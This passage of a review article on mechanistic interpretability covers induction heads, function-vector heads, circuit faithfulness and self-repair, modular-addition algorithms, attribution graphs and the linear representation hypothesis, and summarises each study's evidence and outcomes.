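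Bajaj and colleagues tested copying in models with seven to nine billion weights. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word in the middle of the list, and measured the probability of every word in the list as the next token. They averaged over 5,000 orderings to cancel out associations in meaning. Several models preferred the word that had followed the repeated one. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the probability of that following word was 4.3 per cent with one induction head removed and 1.4 per cent with 100 removed. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.42 to 0.02 per cent. Removing random heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some of those heads normally suppress copying. Llama-3.1-8B hardly preferred the following word to begin with, so removing heads could not reduce the preference much.

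The same team also asked models to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples of the task. Only Llama and Qwen learned to do this, and both lost more accuracy without induction heads than without the same number of random heads. However, Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 across all heads in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only 3 per cent of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. The two teams cannot have measured quite the same quantity, and the ranking used to choose which heads to remove may be less selective than one would expect from the formula.

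Repetition in real text is often ambiguous, because the same word may have been followed by different words earlier. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* examined how models resolve this ambiguity. In one example, the text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and its bridge, then returns to the Alamo, and the model has to predict the word after "San". An induction head in an early layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", but one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio".

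Induction heads appear to depend on heads in earlier layers that carry information about the surrounding context. In artificial sequences where a token's successor depended on the tokens before it, removing a head that attends to the previous token affected an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. Induction in trained language models is therefore more flexible than literal copying, although it still works by looking back at something earlier in the sequence.

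Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online audit, gives the most favourable assessment of the evidence. It calls induction heads arguably the strongest mechanistic claim in the field and rates them "Triangulated" because weights, attention patterns, ablations and training curves all support the same mechanism. It describes the claim as general-purpose copying on repeated sequences, so the audit supports the claims that induction heads exist and copy, but has little bearing on whether they produce most in-context learning in large models. It also asserts that the mechanism consists of exactly two components, with no redundancy, which fits two-layer models much better than the larger ones that Wang studied.

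### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by whether models predict late tokens better than early ones in ordinary text. Most other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues chose the loss on late tokens over few-shot learning because it was more general, and they expected the two to be correlated.

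There are good reasons to think induction heads might not explain in-context learning. Ordinary text often repeats itself. In the data that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7 per cent of tokens completed a pair of neighbouring tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A model can copy usefully more often later in a text, which directly lowers the loss on late tokens. But an induction head cannot copy an answer such as "Cairo" from a prompt that does not contain it.

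After the jump, the loss-based measure was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights, which Olsson and colleagues found strange. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score excludes. Few-shot ability is well known to improve with size, so a measure that gives a tiny model and a large one about the same score cannot be a good guide to it.

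In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) propose calling Olsson and colleagues' measure the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Using different names for the two measures resolves much of the apparent conflict in the later literature.

### Removing heads and testing few-shot accuracy

Crosbie and Shutova ran the first large test of the role of induction heads in few-shot learning. They removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by replacing each head's output with its average. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In some tasks, the model had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as Q A Q A, and "Bar" if they did not. In another, it had to label a fruit followed by an animal "Foo" and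 a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
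| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The examples in the word-pair task never contained a word from the query, so the model had to match one fruit with another. This supports Olsson and colleagues' idea that induction heads match similar items as well as identical ones.

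Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the repetition task, doing this to 1 per cent of Llama's heads reduced accuracy to 65.3 per cent, close to the effect of removing them. In InternLM2, it usually reduced accuracy more than removal did. These experiments connect the loss of accuracy to the induction pattern itself, not just to heads that score well.

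Crosbie and Shutova compared accuracy on standard language tasks with ten examples and with none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1 per cent of its heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 per cent. On judging the sentiment of film reviews, removing induction heads eliminated the benefit. Detecting hate speech was an exception in Llama, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but noted that their experiments could not show whether there were others.

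Yin and Steinhardt thought that another mechanism had confounded the result. Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had found in 2023 that some attention heads carry a compact summary of the task in the prompt. Adding this summary, a function vector, to the stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

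S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2 per cent of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But in most models, a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Removing heads by induction score alone can therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

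They controlled for this by sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2 per cent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Without the control, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With the control, in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

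The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The ablations thus support Olsson and colleagues on the measure they used, but contradict the popular reading of their paper.

Yin and Steinhardt's design favours function-vector heads because researchers identify these heads by how much they improve answers in few-shot tasks, but identify induction heads by where they attend in random text. Heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks will tend to affect others. Yin and Steinhardt selected and evaluated heads on separate tasks, which prevents direct leakage but does not remove this advantage. However, the advantage cannot explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

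The choice of tasks probably accounts for more of the disagreement. All of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks are classifications, and the examples normally include the correct label, so the model can solve them by finding a similar example and copying what followed it, which is what an induction head does. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require the model to produce an answer from its own knowledge.

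*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the controlled ablations in models of up to three billion weights and found that the balance depends on how a model gets its layers. It compared a standard model with a grown model, which starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, and a looped model, which applies the same block of layers twice. All three were trained on 100 billion tokens of the same text.

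In all of these models, few-shot performance depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard model. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads that had formed before the first duplication, which the training method then copied.

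Kapl and colleagues also removed 9 per cent of heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage, but in the standard model, removing function-vector heads did more throughout the 4,096-token context. This pattern is plausible if a model identifies the kind of text or task early and then finds more and more material to copy.

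### Changing what models learn to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on but not what it needed in order to learn, so two teams changed the training data or the training signal.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding snippets of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. Snippets preceded half of the texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with the copy reversed, a mixture of both kinds, or only ordinary text. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

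The snippets increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model trained with snippets averaged 22.5 per cent at the smallest size, compared with 22.7 for the model trained on ordinary text alone. The averages were 23.9 and 23.6 at the middle size, and 24.3 and 24.2 at the largest. On 19 simpler tasks similar to those of Yin and Steinhardt, the largest model did best when trained without snippets.

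More induction did not mean more in-context learning, although the scores were so low that a difference would have been hard to detect. The ablations were more informative. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, especially in the models trained only on ordinary text. Those models had fewer induction heads, but the heads were more important, while the snippets seem to have added redundant ones. Sabry and Belz did not control for overlap with function-vector heads, which may account for part of this effect.

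Şahin and colleagues did the reverse and removed most of the reward for copying. Their method, called Hapax, ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. Formally, it leaves out position j if there is an earlier position i with

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

The model still receives these tokens as input, but its predictions of them do not count towards the loss. They made up 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

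By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than that of an ordinary model of the same size. Only one of its heads ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the sudden jump did not occur. The loss of training signal was not the cause, because a control model that ignored equally many tokens at random could still repeat sequences. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.5 per cent for the control model, 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the Hapax model.

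The Hapax model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time. A run with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

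The Hapax model's lead in the stricter comparison is not good evidence that it learns better, because its training also gave it a reason to avoid repetition. On every token that counted in training, repeating what had followed the previous token earlier was wrong. Six of the model's ten highest-scoring heads suppressed the token they attended to. Avoiding repetition helps when no earlier answer can be right, but hurts when one often is. In three tasks that involve whole sentences, the Hapax model scored 9.4 per cent under standard conditions, compared with 39.2 for the other model. Once the examples excluded the correct answer, it scored 18.1 per cent, compared with 4.7. The safer conclusion is that these models can learn tasks from examples without the jump and with much weaker copying.

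In the same experiment, the token-loss difference across all tokens rose suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Olsson and colleagues had therefore found a real and abrupt change in how models use context, but it was mostly a change in copying.

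These results have limitations. The main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, although two further runs on different hardware showed similar trends. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks. The Hapax model also retained about a third of the ordinary model's ability to copy random sequences, so it still had weak induction.

### Do function-vector heads develop from induction heads?

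Induction heads might still help few-shot learning develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined saved versions of seven Pythia models and found strong induction heads after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve as the function-vector heads developed.

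Many individual heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes a better one easier to learn, and that the better one then replaces it in the same head. If so, ablations of fully trained models underestimate the importance of induction heads, because the most useful ones have already become function-vector heads.

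They also consider the possibility that these heads keep performing induction but take on other work as well, which lowers their induction scores. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially impaired in-context learning, which is hard to explain if the heads are useful because they combine both mechanisms. The developmental account also doesn't explain every function-vector head, since some never had high induction scores.

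Training with Hapax is the closest anyone has come to testing whether the early stage is necessary. Function-vector heads still formed in those models, and removing them still reduced few-shot accuracy. Function-vector heads can therefore form without a sudden wave of strong induction heads. They may still require weak ones, which the training did not eliminate. Şahin and colleagues found one reason induction heads are hard to prevent. When they inserted the output of a trained layer with a previous-token head into an untrained model, the highest induction score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads also serve other purposes, such as assembling words from their pieces, and once they exist, some later heads tend towards induction without being trained to.

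### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models contain heads that attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its probability | Observation in many model families, against untrained and evenly spread attention | Confirmed |
| These heads work by reading what a previous-token head wrote | Analysis of weights in small models; signs of another route in GPT-2 | Confirmed in a narrower form |
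| Induction heads help to cause the copying of repeated text | Ablations with random controls in models of up to nine billion weights | Confirmed |
| They produce most of the token-loss difference in small models without MLP layers | Ablations | Confirmed |
| They produce most of the token-loss difference in large models | Ablations that show a contribution but do not establish a majority | Confirmed in a narrower form |
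| They produce most few-shot learning in large models | Ablations that control for function-vector heads; training with less copying | Refuted as stated; they remain important where the answer is in the prompt |
| Few-shot learning requires the sudden formation of strong induction heads | Training without the reward for copying, at one and 2.8 billion weights | Refuted as stated |
| Function-vector heads cannot develop without any earlier induction | None that removes induction completely | Untested |

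## Can a behaviour be traced to a small circuit?

Induction heads perform one step, but most behaviours need several, so researchers look for a circuit that explains the whole behaviour. In a language model, a circuit is usually a set of attention heads and MLP layers (the nodes) and some of the connections between them (the edges).

The claim that a small circuit carries out a behaviour can mean that the circuit reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled (sufficiency), that the model loses the behaviour without the circuit (necessity), or that no other circuit or explanation fits equally well (uniqueness). Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, if a model has two independent routes to the same answer, each route is sufficient but neither is necessary.

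### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On average, the model's score for the right name was 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

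One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads that do this. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along chosen paths without changing its other effects. They found 26 such heads among the model's 144 and grouped them into seven classes.

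| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads | 9 in total | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
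| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Here the induction heads help mark the position of the first "John" rather than copy a name, and this leads later heads to avoid that position.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences that contained three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit alone gave a score difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so its faithfulness was 87 per cent.

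However, the researchers left all the MLP layers running. When they disabled every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads alone are not enough.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

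### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The paper then measured the indirect-object circuit again in several ways.

Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the score differences for two sentences are 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 100 per cent. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave their circuit a substantially higher score.

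They had also defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating edges at every position lowered the score. Results also varied greatly between sentences, so the average of 87 per cent is a poor guide to the score for any one sentence.

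The choice of ablation partly determines the task being tested, so these differences are not just measurement error. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal, and so tests only how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide which task they expect the circuit to perform and describe their procedure exactly. A claim that a circuit is sufficient is specific to the prompts and ablation used to test it.

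### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads copied the name instead. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that layers also compensate for one another in models trained without dropout.

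Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's score. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, changes later in the model made up the other 0.3. They found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that the model did better without the head.

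Perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. If the correct token's score is 15 and normalisation raises it by 2 per cent, the score recovers by 0.3 without any backup component.

Self-repair makes it hard to test whether a component is necessary by removing it alone. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing the same sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes everything relevant, the two should still perform alike. They did when the sets were random or were whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between them, almost as large as the original score difference. The circuit therefore omits components that can do much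 of the task when others are missing.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. Independence requires the performance of what remains after removing the circuit to be unrelated to the original model's. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges added at random.

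| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into networks by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Equivalence is a strict standard, because a circuit that always scored 1 per cent below the model would fail. The other failures are more informative. After the indirect-object circuit was removed, the model still contained information relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues could also delete about 20 per cent of that circuit's edges, and half of those in the year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

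The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. The published circuits are therefore incomplete and partly redundant, but they contain parts of the model that matter for the task.

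### Rival explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested uniqueness on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

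The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem of multiple explanations.

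XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a network's behaviour on it rules out few explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by an unnecessary connection, since the search did not require them to be minimal. But preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

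Alternative circuits also exist in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Faithfulness alone would have favoured this smaller circuit, which came within 0.1 of the full model's score difference, while the complete circuit missed by 0.46. The smaller circuit proved clearly worse only when they removed further heads.

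Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. This is a reasonable defence of circuits as approximations, but it is weaker if the aim is to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on others.

### A complete algorithm for modular addition

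Researchers have traced behaviour to circuits most completely in small networks that do a single task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p, such as 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

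The trained network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2. The network adds the angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. With a single frequency, neighbouring answers can score almost as well. The network therefore adds the scores for several frequencies, which all agree only on the right one.

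Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the weights and activations, and confirmed it by ablating particular frequencies. The algorithm also explained grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. Measurements based on the algorithm showed that it had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later extended the analysis to other mathematical operations in the same type of transformer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circular representation as established and uses experiments and mathematical theory to explain how training produces it in two-layer networks. But the exact algorithm can change with the training settings, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review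 of earlier work.

The task has only 12,769 possible sums when p = 113, and its mathematics was already well understood. The explanation also covers the whole network. This result therefore shows that researchers can fully recover a learned algorithm, but not that a large model performs each behaviour in a small, separable part.

### Better metrics

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark for methods that find circuits automatically. It defines faithfulness as

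f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in score between two competing answers, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. One of its metrics rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, averages the gap between f and 1 over all circuit sizes, so it also penalises a circuit that outperforms the model.

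A distance of 0 is perfect, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the indirect-object task in four models with up to eight billion weights. On difficult school science questions, the best score for the largest of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, was 0.18.

These are large improvements over chance, but they do not prove that the circuits are tiny. The distance gives equal weight to every circuit size, from none of the edges to all of them. A method that found useless circuits with fewer than 3 per cent of the edges and perfect ones with more would still score about 0.03.

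Using a published circuit as the answer key creates a further problem when testing AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent may remember the right circuit instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the indirect-object circuit, including the roles and numbers of individual heads.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built circuits from units smaller than whole heads and MLP layers, because these often do many unrelated things. It used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to imitate what the MLP layers compute. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph shows how the latents active on a single prompt influence one another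 and the output.

With the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed and add error terms that correct the remaining differences. The outputs then match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. In one example graph, paths that began in the prompt rather than in an error term accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output.

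The better evidence comes from interventions on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When they suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

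Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. More systematic tests compared the effects of the same change in the replacement model and in the original model. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

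Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there, which is the main thing an account of induction has to explain. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method.

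### Training models to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the method for finding circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They replaced all activity outside the circuit with its average over the whole training data, which gives the circuit less help than averaging over similar sentences would.

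These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type. Across the tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the model ablated, and removing them severely damaged performance.

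Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made these errors, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on the inputs used to find the circuit.

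Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. Transformers can therefore use small, readable circuits, but ordinary training does not seem to favour them.

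### Outcomes

| Wording | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit is sufficient for a behaviour | Ablations with random controls | Confirmed in a narrower form: on average, for simple tasks and a stated ablation |
| A model cannot perform a behaviour without the published circuit's components | Removal of heads and edges; self-repair | Refuted as stated; removing circuits still does more damage than removing random edges elsewhere |
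| Matching a network's behaviour and passing causal tests identifies a single explanation | Exhaustive searches of very small networks | Refuted as stated |
| Researchers can recover the whole algorithm that a network has learned | Analysis and ablation of toy models for modular addition | Confirmed in a narrower form: for small networks with one well-understood task |
| Small circuits account for most of what large language models do | Attribution graphs for selected prompts, whose failures may be due to the method | Untested |

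## Are concepts represented as directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Several interpretability methods rely on it. Each latent in an attribution graph corresponds to a direction, and linear probes and steering vectors are themselves directions. The hypothesis grew out of research on word analogies and now has several meanings, some much easier to test than others.

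### Word analogies

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied an early neural language model that gave each word one fixed vector. The step from "apple" to "apples" was about the same as the step from "car" to "cars". Starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led to a point very close to "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed

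y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and chose the word whose vector made the smallest angle with y. Their best vectors answered 39.6 per cent of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". With a vocabulary of 82,000 words, guessing would almost never succeed.

How well word vectors solved analogies depended heavily on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on an older analogy test and less than 30 per cent on a larger one called BATS. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016), which introduced BATS, found the same gap with GloVe vectors trained for that study. These vectors scored 80.4 per cent on the older test and 28.5 per cent on BATS, so the difference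 came from the test. More than half of the older test's questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals, while BATS gives equal weight to 40 relations. Another set of vectors in the 2016 paper, built from word counts, scored 77 per cent on capitals and zero on animals and their homes, such as "fox" and "den".

Even correct answers to word analogies may depend little on a shared direction. The standard method excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed this rule and found that the method returned the third word 93 per cent of the time. For "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", it would usually return "scream". With the rule restored, a baseline that ignored the first two words and chose the nearest neighbour of the third got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because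 words like "banana" and "bananas" are already close together. Across all categories, the full method scored 60 per cent with one set of vectors, 36 points above this baseline. The directions were real, but the raw scores overstated their contribution.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured whether pairs of words with the same relation have similar offsets. The real pairs were more consistent than randomly matched ones, but scores were low for relations of meaning. The same pattern appears in much newer vectors. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-ADA-002 answered 76 per cent of the BATS questions on inflections, such as plurals and past tenses, but only about 10 per cent of those on factual relations or on others such as synonymy.

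### The strong and weak versions

Elhage and colleagues extended the idea from words to features in their 2022 paper on superposition. In a linear representation, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. Computing x₁ from the text may take many nonlinear steps, and only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to tend to use this format because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. They also noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

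Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between the strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, and the weak version, which covers some. Several teams have proposed counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it claims only that some features are directions. A single example confirms it but is not evidence about any other feature or model. Even features with the same name can differ. One team studied gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other. Results for older models also may not hold for newer ones.

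Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with many specific ones. A researcher fixes the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data, and then asks whether a linear map can read the feature with an acceptably small error. In symbols, there must be a matrix W and a vector b such that

E[ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

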